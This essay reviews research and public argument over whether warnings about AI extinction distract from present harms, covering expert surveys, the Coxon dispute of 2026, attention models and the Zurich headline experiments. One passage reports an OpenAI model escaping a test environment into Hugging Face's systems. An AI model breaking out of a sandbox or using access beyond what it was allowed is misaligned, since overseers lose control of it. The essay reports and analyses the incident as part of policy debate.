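An earlier survey asked researchers to rate several worries rather than pick the top one, and most were seriously concerned about more than one. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts described eleven scenarios to 1,345 researchers and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. But 73% also said it of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

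O'Donovan and colleagues criticized this series of surveys for asking researchers to forecast extinction as if they had special knowledge of it, and noted that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said she had ignored her invitation and suspected the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. Another researcher, Dietterich, doubted that most respondents performed "a careful risk analysis", a doubt that would also apply to their answers about misinformation.

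A more recent study makes the ranking less clear. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading one another's reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years if nobody took new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, concentration of power 3.47, and false information 3.44. These differences are too small to support any firm order.

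The experts also gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, against 12.8% for false information. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The panel consisted of experts in AI's risks, not a cross-section of the field. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that experts regard only present harms as serious.

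O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers deal with risks that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey supports the view that most researchers have priorities other than extinction risk, but it can't show that speculation causes neglect of present harms, because they measured what researchers feared and didn't test whether fear of extinction drew attention away from other problems.

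### The Coxon dispute of September 2026

Hanna and Bender extended their argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and utopia as two forms of the same hype. The largest public quarrel since 2023 began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described his resignation as one of a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry.

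Welch (2026) reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that current Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote in a post viewed 37 million times that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about the risk.

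The distraction argument returned within two days in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which was kinder to the people giving the warning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and thought Coxon's posts were useful evidence of what people at the companies believe. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually but has never seen a convincing account of how it would kill every human. His main charge was that ten years of "Doomer" talk had made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Each time someone predicts the end of the world, he wrote, "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more". This is a stronger version of Nature's point about investment, though the success of the products could again explain the money.

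In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball also accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He blamed journalists for failing to ask how Hubinger had arrived at his number. He cited Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers behind the University College London survey, for the view that such claims can create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not".

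Ball's most original point was that talk of rogue machines diverts responsibility from the company to its product. Asked on CNN how AI might cause extinction, Coxon had cited an OpenAI model that got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", but Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards against hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. Ball is right that the phrase can let a company off too lightly, but the incident is still relevant to loss of control, which might happen partly through engineers' carelessness.

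Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who builds models of complex systems, thought the alarm was directed at the wrong field. In Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, he observed that the usual scenarios end with an engineered virus or a nuclear war. He argued that people who take those scenarios seriously should be just as alarmed about weak defenses against pandemics and the lack of nuclear disarmament. Floridi had complained in 2015 that superintelligence distracted people from the world's other evils. Benthall's version is harder to dismiss, because the neglected problems are the means by which AI is supposed to kill everyone.

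Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) returned the dispute to present harms. It cited a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and that the chatbot had added nonexistent parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the error. Jacobin also blamed the military's trust in Palantir's Maven software for a strike that killed Iranian schoolgirls, although how much the software contributed is disputed. The article described students who rely on chatbots to think for them and graduate with weaker memories and less persistence.

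Jacobin's explanation was that people are so "fixated" on superintelligence that they forget all this, but its own sources suggest otherwise. CNN published the story of the Chinese ship on September 18, and The New York Times and The Washington Post ran the pieces it cites on AI in education on September 15 and 22. Large news organizations were investigating present harms during the same two weeks in which Coxon was the center of attention, though they might have done more of it without him.

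### How the list of present harms changed

In 2016 Crawford and Calo's examples were nearly all systems that sorted people, such as defendants or hospital patients. The typical victim was someone an institution had misjudged. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", were still concerned about that in 2023, but they put the dangers from generative AI and the companies behind it first. By September 2026 Ball's examples were fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations against artists and deepfakes that undermine democracy, while Jacobin's began with war. Job loss has been on critics' lists since Ng's interviews in 2015. Discrimination has not gone away, as the Workday case shows, but it no longer dominates those lists.

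Many of the newer harms come from general-purpose models made by a few companies, including those whose staff warn about extinction. In 2016, by contrast, the firm that sold risk scores to a Florida court had almost nothing to do with the laboratories trying to build superintelligence. The present harms have also become larger. A chatbot's mistake that nearly starts a fight between two nuclear powers is a present failure that could have led to a catastrophe without superintelligence.

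The changing list of present harms makes neglect harder to measure. If newspapers now publish less about biased risk scores and more about deepfakes and military AI, a researcher who searches only for "algorithmic bias" will find a decline, even if total coverage of present harms has grown.

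## The argument step by step

Critics usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two and leave the reader to fill in the steps. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attention and resources are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some that present harms would otherwise have received.
3. That loss does more harm than the talk prevents.
4. Therefore, people should talk less about extinction.

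The claims that attention is limited and that extinction talk diverts it are factual, so people with opposite moral views could agree on how to test them. The second of these claims is the distraction hypothesis. The comparison of harms is partly factual, because it depends on how likely extinction is, whether warnings make it less likely, and how much damage follows when governments neglect present harms. But people who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether a small chance of everyone's death outweighs certain injustice to some people now. The recommendation to talk less about extinction also involves a value judgment, since it assumes that attention should go wherever it prevents the most harm.

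Someone can therefore accept both factual premises and reject the conclusion. An AI safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might admit that warnings about it draw some attention away from the victims of biased software, but still think the warnings are justified.

Critics also differ in how much they want to reduce talk of extinction risk. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch complains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable existing models urgently need governing. But the group takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making advanced AI the sole focus. This position is easier to defend than a call for silence, because AlgorithmWatch only has to show that the debate would improve if some of it moved to the models people already use, not that extinction talk has done more harm than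 good overall.

### How limited attention is

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every arena of public debate has a fixed "carrying capacity". *Junk News Bubbles* (2020), which models how stories rise and fall online, defends that idea for the internet. The web has room for any number of stories, but its users still have limited time, money and "surplus compassion". In the model, the visibility of all stories adds up to one, so whatever one story gains, the others lose. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about real audiences.

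The COVID-19 pandemic was a real-world test of whether one concern displaces another. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change but did not worry less about it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI also suggest that worry about one risk does not reduce worry about another. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), summarizing the pandemic study in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, report that attention to terrorism fell too, while attention to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic directly affected, rose.

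The premise that attention is limited is probably true, but it is doubtful that worry is limited in the same way. Even if attention is limited, that doesn't determine which subjects will lose it. The pandemic drew attention away from some problems and towards others, and talk of extinction could likewise draw attention away from present harms or towards them.

### Four ways extinction talk might distract

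Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out differently. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, in which they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist later.

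A further premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion is that extinction talk does distract from those harms. This version includes no claim about whether the distraction is worth it, so refuting the argument would not refute any value judgments on that question.

Swoboda and colleagues built this version from Nature's editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and an MIT Technology Review report on critics such as Gebru, and they do not attribute all of it to any one of these sources. Ethics and Information Technology published their paper in November 2025. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter and so is one of the distraction argument's targets.

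Swoboda and colleagues attribute the boom in AI investment to ChatGPT, though extinction warnings could also have contributed. They add that such warnings need not portray AI as all-powerful, since some concern ordinary language models helping someone make a biological weapon. A bigger problem for the critics is that investment does not clearly lead to distraction. If fear of extinction did attract investors, companies would probably release more AI products, and release them sooner, which would increase present harms. That would be a serious objection to extinction talk, but the harm would come from the extra products, not from a loss of attention.

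The reply about executives is less persuasive. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the May 2023 statement, but a list of signatures doesn't show whom ministers listen to. They also argue that executives have long dominated policy discussions in many industries because of their money and power, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives would have had influence without any talk of extinction, but those who warn that their own product might kill everyone are doing something tobacco executives did not do, and may gain a different kind of authority from it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms. They blame the profit motive rather than talk of extinction, which they think strengthens the case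 for regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on corporate framing is two news stories from 2024. In February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies respond to immediate harms that hurt their brands, and that OpenAI preferred to restrict discussion of every kind of harm.

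Neither story is strong evidence. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company can apologize for one while steering lawmakers' attention towards the distant future. OpenAI could also have restrained its staff while its executives talked freely about extinction. A better objection is that the strategy would be risky, since frightening the public about AI could easily lead to more regulation now. That gives us reason to doubt that companies would choose it, but doesn't prove that none did. Swoboda and colleagues admit that talk of extinction could distract people if it was abstract, concerned only AI that doesn't exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

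They observe that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples refute the claim that politicians ignored present harms, but the distraction argument doesn't need a claim that strong. Politicians might still have done more about present harms without the concern about extinction, since even a vetoed bill takes up hearings and staff time.

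Swoboda and colleagues are most convincing when they challenge the step from these effects to distraction. Investment could grow, and executives could dominate every hearing, without taking anything away from work on present harms. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may increase attention to other risks, because many kinds of failure might lead to extinction. They call the evidence for this only "suggestive".

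They also concede that the four effects could still cause "some" distraction, and that the two concerns can call for different work. Someone worried about present harms might want to remove prejudiced and abusive material from a model's training data. On certain views of extinction risk, that work would do nothing to reduce the risk, so a laboratory with only one team to spare would have to choose between the two concerns.

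The paper concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That is fair to the evidence critics had offered, but a lack of support for a claim is not evidence that it is false. The reconstruction also omits the simplest version of the argument, in which news about extinction displaces news about present harms without attracting investors or influencing legislators. The paper does not list limited attention as a premise, and Swoboda and colleagues mention it only when they dispute it. They discuss an essay that relies on this premise, but they use the essay for a separate argument, that humans would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could kill everyone.

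### Finite attention and copying

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, gives the clearest account by any critic of how the distraction would work. It starts from the limits on institutions. Governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also have finite attention, and they "take cues from each other about what to attend to".

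Each person's attention is limited, and because people copy what others attend to, everyone's attention can shift together. Once prominent people start to talk about extinction, others attend to it because they see it getting attention, and it becomes the subject of public debate. Regulators and researchers then choose which risks to work on with superintelligence in mind. Regulators may write rules that suit other problems badly, and both groups have less time for those problems. None of this requires bad faith. Richards and colleagues thought that most researchers who raised the alarm were sincere and had not considered the side effects.

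Unlike the version that Swoboda and colleagues examined, the essay also compares the harms. Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president wrote it, and they consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely". They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity, but which societies spend little on because the money would have to come from more pressing problems. They want some research on extinction risk to continue, but deny that the risk should be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

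Richards and colleagues expect extinction talk to take attention from AI's present harms, including biased decisions and effects on workers and privacy, and from problems outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Their mechanism doesn't determine how much attention each group would lose. If extinction talk takes attention mostly from climate change and nuclear war, total attention to AI grows, and AI's present harms may lose none. That would give climate campaigners a good reason to complain, but it would not support the distraction argument as AI ethics researchers usually make it.

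The essay also claims that giving priority to extinction may weaken efforts against known risks, while "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't justify this asymmetry, because an hour a regulator spends on biased hiring software is also unavailable for superintelligence. The claim needs a separate assumption. Richards and colleagues supply it at the end of the essay, where they say that solving today's problems may also prevent extinction. People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous in new ways will not accept this assumption.

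Copying is also less predictable than the essay suggests. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, modeled a society with two competing problems, such as climate change and the economy. People learn about the economy largely from their own bills and wages, and about climate change largely from what others around them think. Each person's concern in the model is a weighted average of firsthand evidence and the opinions of people around them, with majority opinions given disproportionate weight. Society prioritizes whichever problem causes more total concern.

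When the two problems were equally and very severe, the one that people learned about from others tended to get too little priority. Concern about it built up in one political group while the other group, which rarely listened to the first, stayed calm. When both problems were less severe, the same problem got too much priority.

Nobody has firsthand experience of human extinction, so it is an extreme case of a problem that people learn about from others. If the model applied to it, copying would exaggerate a slight danger of extinction and hide a grave one. Critics would then need to know how serious the danger was before they could use copying to show that it gets too much attention, and the two sides disagree about that. But Yoon and Yang's model fits this debate only loosely, because it assumes that action on one problem directly obstructs action on the other and gives experts no special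 influence. Many present harms are also hard to see firsthand. For example, a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why.

### Why a falling share does not prove a loss

Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could be useful "in at least one way", because it draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety. If it also draws attention to AI in general, present harms can get more attention than before even as extinction takes a larger share of the debate.

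Some simple arithmetic makes this clearer. Let T be all the attention that people pay to AI, s the share that goes to extinction, and H the attention left for present harms. Then:

H = (1 − s)T

Suppose that T starts at 100 units and extinction's share is 10%, which leaves 90 units for present harms. Extinction's share then rises to 30%. What happens to present harms depends on the total:

| Total attention to AI (T) | Extinction's share (s) | Attention to present harms (H) |
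|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 110 | 30% | 77 |
| 129 | 30% | 90 |
| 150 | 30% | 105 |

If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 20 units, as the distraction argument predicts. If it grows to 110, they still lose 13. They break even at a total of about 129, when 70% of the total equals the original 90 units, and at 150 they gain 15. A researcher who measured only shares would find the same fall from 90% to 70% in each case.

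But growth doesn't prove there was no distraction. Suppose the total would have reached 150 anyway, because of ChatGPT. If extinction's share had stayed at 10%, present harms would have received 135 units instead of 105, so they received 15 more units than before but 30 fewer than they could have. Present harms lost nothing only if the extra extinction talk caused at least two-thirds of the growth from 100 to 150. In that case, the total without it would have reached no more than about 117, of which 90% is 105. People who cite rising interest in algorithmic bias as proof that nothing was lost are assuming, usually without saying so, that extinction talk caused much of the rise or took little of the attention.

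The formula simplifies by counting all attention to AI as attention to either extinction or present harms, but much of it goes to new products, share prices and medical discoveries. Extinction could take attention from those topics instead, in which case present harms would lose none even if total attention to AI stayed the same.

The shares in the example are also invented, and 30% is probably far too high for news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. The count doesn't reflect how prominent each story was, so it may understate the influence of a few dramatic front pages. Smaller shares make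 distraction a smaller problem. If extinction's share tripled from 2% to 6%, total coverage would have to grow by only a little over 4% for present harms to get as much coverage as before.

Kalashi and colleagues found a real example of a changing share outside AI. They studied 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky from before and after the US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. In the three months after the war began, the share of an average user's reposts that went to politics other than the conflicts in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine fell by 3.9 percentage points. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the war had crowded out other politics.

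But users who reposted more about Iran generally reposted more about other subjects too, so a subject's share of reposts often fell even as the number of reposts about it rose. Many people who had rarely reposted anything about wars also joined in. Posts about Israel and Palestine did best. Users reposted more of them as they reposted more about Iran, and the subject's average share rose by 0.3 points. Kalashi and colleagues write that the results "qualify a simple zero-sum account of attention".

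For AI, much depends on whether people connect extinction with present harms as closely as these users connected Iran with Gaza. They might, because the same companies and often the same models are involved in both. But AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other's work, and their readers may do the same. The Bluesky figures also can't show that interest in one war caused interest in another, since some users may have spent more time online that spring. And a repost takes a second, so reposting can expand much more easily than a parliament's timetable or a foundation's budget.

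## Experiments on whether extinction warnings lower concern about present harms

If talk of extinction distracts people, someone who has just read about it should take biased software or lost jobs less seriously than someone who has not. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first large experiments to test this. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the results in April 2025.

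### How the Zurich experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first, on February 1, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

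Each person belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, because a newspaper's tone or politics might otherwise have affected people's answers.

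Participants then rated statements about extinction-level dangers, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability. They later realized that it might mix up how probable people thought an outcome was with how bad they thought it would be. In the second experiment, participants therefore gave two separate ratings from 1 to 10: how likely the outcome was within the next ten years (likelihood), and how significant its impact would be if it occurred (impact). The third experiment used all three measures, with capability rated on both the 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales.

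### What the headlines changed

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did. On the five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. On the ten-point scale, they were 0.31 points higher, but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

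The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen in the same group. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi report:

| Experiment | Question about present harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| 2 (May) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
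| 2 (May) | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| 3 (June) | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 (June) | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 3 (June) | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 3 (June) | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

In six of the seven comparisons, people who had read about extinction rated present harms slightly higher, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause. Most of these increases are too small to distinguish from chance.

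A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of a headline with no effect will still pass. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses (18 for the first experiment, 27 for the second and 24 for the third), filing them publicly before collecting the data. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those 69 tests would probably have passed by chance. Adjusted p-values are higher than the originals to allow for this. The rise of 0.36 in the second experiment had a p-value of 0.03 before adjustment but 0.37 after, so it could easily be due to chance.

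Adjusting for multiple comparisons guards against false discoveries by making every effect harder to establish, including a distraction effect. A critic of extinction talk could fairly object if researchers used a method that makes distraction hard to detect and then treated the failure to detect it as good news. A better way to judge the results is to ask how large a distraction effect could be and still fit the data.

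### The result that supports the critics

In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A p-value of 0.049 would have counted as a significant distraction effect, although the evidence would have been almost the same.

Distraction was most likely to appear in ratings of how significant present harms are. On the BMJ essay's account, readers may come to think that misinformation matters less next to annihilation, even if they don't think it has become rarer. The second experiment fits that account well, since its participants rated present harms as less significant but, if anything, more likely.

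The third experiment, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, did not reproduce the fall. The impact of present harms rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between this result and the second experiment's −0.42 is larger than chance would usually produce. Half of the second sample was British, while the third was entirely American. Participants in the second experiment also rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all. Either difference might explain the gap, or the second experiment's result might have been a fluke.

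### How large a fall the third experiment rules out

The published figures allow a rough calculation of the uncertainty around each result. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value. For impact in the third experiment, the standard error is therefore 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.146. A 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

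0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

The same calculation gives −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. On the five-point scale, the interval for capability is +0.02 to +0.22, which excludes any fall. Hoes and Gilardi did not publish these intervals, which are calculated from rounded numbers and not adjusted for the number of tests. They suggest that in June 2024 the extinction headlines did not lower any of these ratings by more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

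A change of 0.2 points is small. It would move a typical person's rating of misinformation from 7.5 to 7.3, for example. But the headlines' effect on their own subject was small too. They raised the capability rating for existential catastrophe by only 0.31 points on this scale, and the interval for present harms includes a fall of up to 0.11 on the same question. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the rating for present harms fell by about a third as much as the rating for existential catastrophe rose. Hoes and Gilardi's data exclude a large distraction effect from a mild warning, but not a modest one.

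Averaging the two results on impact, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant. Averaging experiments with different samples and procedures is questionable, and Hoes and Gilardi designed the third experiment to settle the matter. Still, the paper's title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, is a stronger claim than the figures support. The text is more careful, concluding that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

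Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the findings, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present problems. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the paper and said he had already changed his mind.

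### What five headlines cannot test

By February 2024, many people in the control group had probably already seen news about the pause letter or the May 2023 statement. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had heard the warnings before. If the publicity of 2023 had lowered concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups could not reveal it. Repeated exposure could also have a different effect from five headlines. A person who reads about extinction every week for two years might become bored with it, or might come to see AI entirely in terms of extinction.

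Participants answered soon after reading, so the results provide little evidence of how long any change lasted. The experiments also covered only two English-speaking countries and recruited from Prolific, whose users choose to answer surveys online. These weaknesses are common in survey research and don't obviously favor either side.

The more serious problem is that participants did not have to choose between concerns. They could rate extinction, bias and misinformation all at 9 out of 10. Distraction in politics usually means that someone gives limited time or money to one issue instead of another. A person could rate bias exactly as before and still write to a representative about superintelligence instead. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to this kind of choice, but the article's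 main text reports only the ratings.

Even the impact ratings are a questionable guide to priorities. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophes about the same as that of present harms and of AI's benefits. They probably used the top of the scale for anything important, so the ratings couldn't show that they thought one thing was far worse than another. Otherwise, the ratings would mean that the loss of humanity matters about as much as misinformation or better medicine. None of the three questions directly measured how worried people were.

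The analysis also tests for distraction in only one direction. One group read headlines about immediate dangers, but the article does not report whether those headlines reduced concern about extinction. Testing Richards and colleagues' claim that the distraction is one-sided would require both results.

### Stronger warnings

Later experiments used longer texts, though none tested the distraction hypothesis as directly. In early 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*). To check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. One passage compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered 97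 Americans who had read the packet and passed a comprehension test.

Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Views of AI's overall effect on society became more negative, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. Confidence in safety testing also appeared to fall, with a Bayes factor of about 37. For views on whether AI would replace human workers, the data fitted no change about seven times better than a change. The data also pointed to little or no change in how much responsibility people gave to developers for harm that AI causes.

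This is mild evidence against distraction. If thinking about catastrophe made people excuse companies for everyday harms, they should have held developers less responsible, and they did not clearly do so. But on jobs, Hou and colleagues asked what AI would be able to do and whether people would prefer it to a human doctor or teacher, not whether they worried about unemployment. The packet also covered harms to society as well as catastrophe, so it was not a pure extinction warning. Most of the questions about responsibility and safety testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone answered them in the same order, so some of the apparent change, or lack of it, may come from the questions. The finding about AI's overall effect on society is more reliable because the wording of that question was the same both times.

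A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon is another kind of warning. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told people that "transformative AI" might arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Hearing about powerful future AI did not distract them from job loss. The result also shows why ratings of worry are a poor measure of political priorities, since people can become more worried without wanting the government to act differently.

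The most intensive warning was a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, took part in a two-sided conversation and answered audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

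People who choose to attend such an event differ from the general public, and one of the speakers helped run the survey. But the shift was large enough to show that five headlines are a weak intervention by comparison. Extinction warnings would most plausibly distract someone who had just come to believe that humanity would probably not survive. Such a person might well stop volunteering for a campaign against face recognition. Kestin and Soares asked only about extinction risk, so their survey cannot show whether anyone in the audience came to care less about present harms.

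### Whether worry is a finite pool

The distraction hypothesis resembles an older one from the psychology of risk, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources, so greater worry about one threat leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers later used it to explain why people seemed more doubtful that climate change was real or severe after the 2008 recession.

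The pandemic gave researchers a much better chance to test whether worry is a fixed quantity, because a frightening new problem appeared almost everywhere within weeks. If it is fixed, COVID-19 should have used up a lot of people's worry. Evensen and colleagues had surveyed a representative sample of British residents about climate change in April 2019. They surveyed the same people again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, and 1,858 replied.

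Of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, only its seriousness for "you and your family" had changed significantly, falling by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When Evensen and colleagues asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19, but when the question was about the United Kingdom, almost equal numbers chose each.

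People did talk less about climate change online. Evensen and colleagues also searched nearly 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) used a record of every link that Facebook users had shared and found that sharing of articles about climate change in the United States dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then fell again.

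Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, studied the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China and suggested that people may have a finite pool of attention but not of worry. This distinction helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and presented this as support for the worry hypothesis. But tweets are closer to a measure of attention, since someone who stops posting about climate change during a pandemic may be just as worried about it.

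Some studies do support the finite pool of worry hypothesis. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. During the pandemic, concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from survey experiments in Europe by Genschel and colleagues. People who read a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read about climate alone. The design resembles Hoes and Gilardi's, but it measured support for policies instead of beliefs about a danger. Distraction may therefore be easier to detect in people's policy preferences than in their level of concern. But another experiment, in Germany, found that the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

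Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied people facing a much closer competing threat. In the autumn of 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine and asked how much the war had changed their lives and how much they worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about such weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The difference remained after controlling for age, sex and region. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed amount of worry, but it does not prove that war makes people worry about the climate. An anxious person may give a high answer to both questions, and nobody had asked these people before the invasion.

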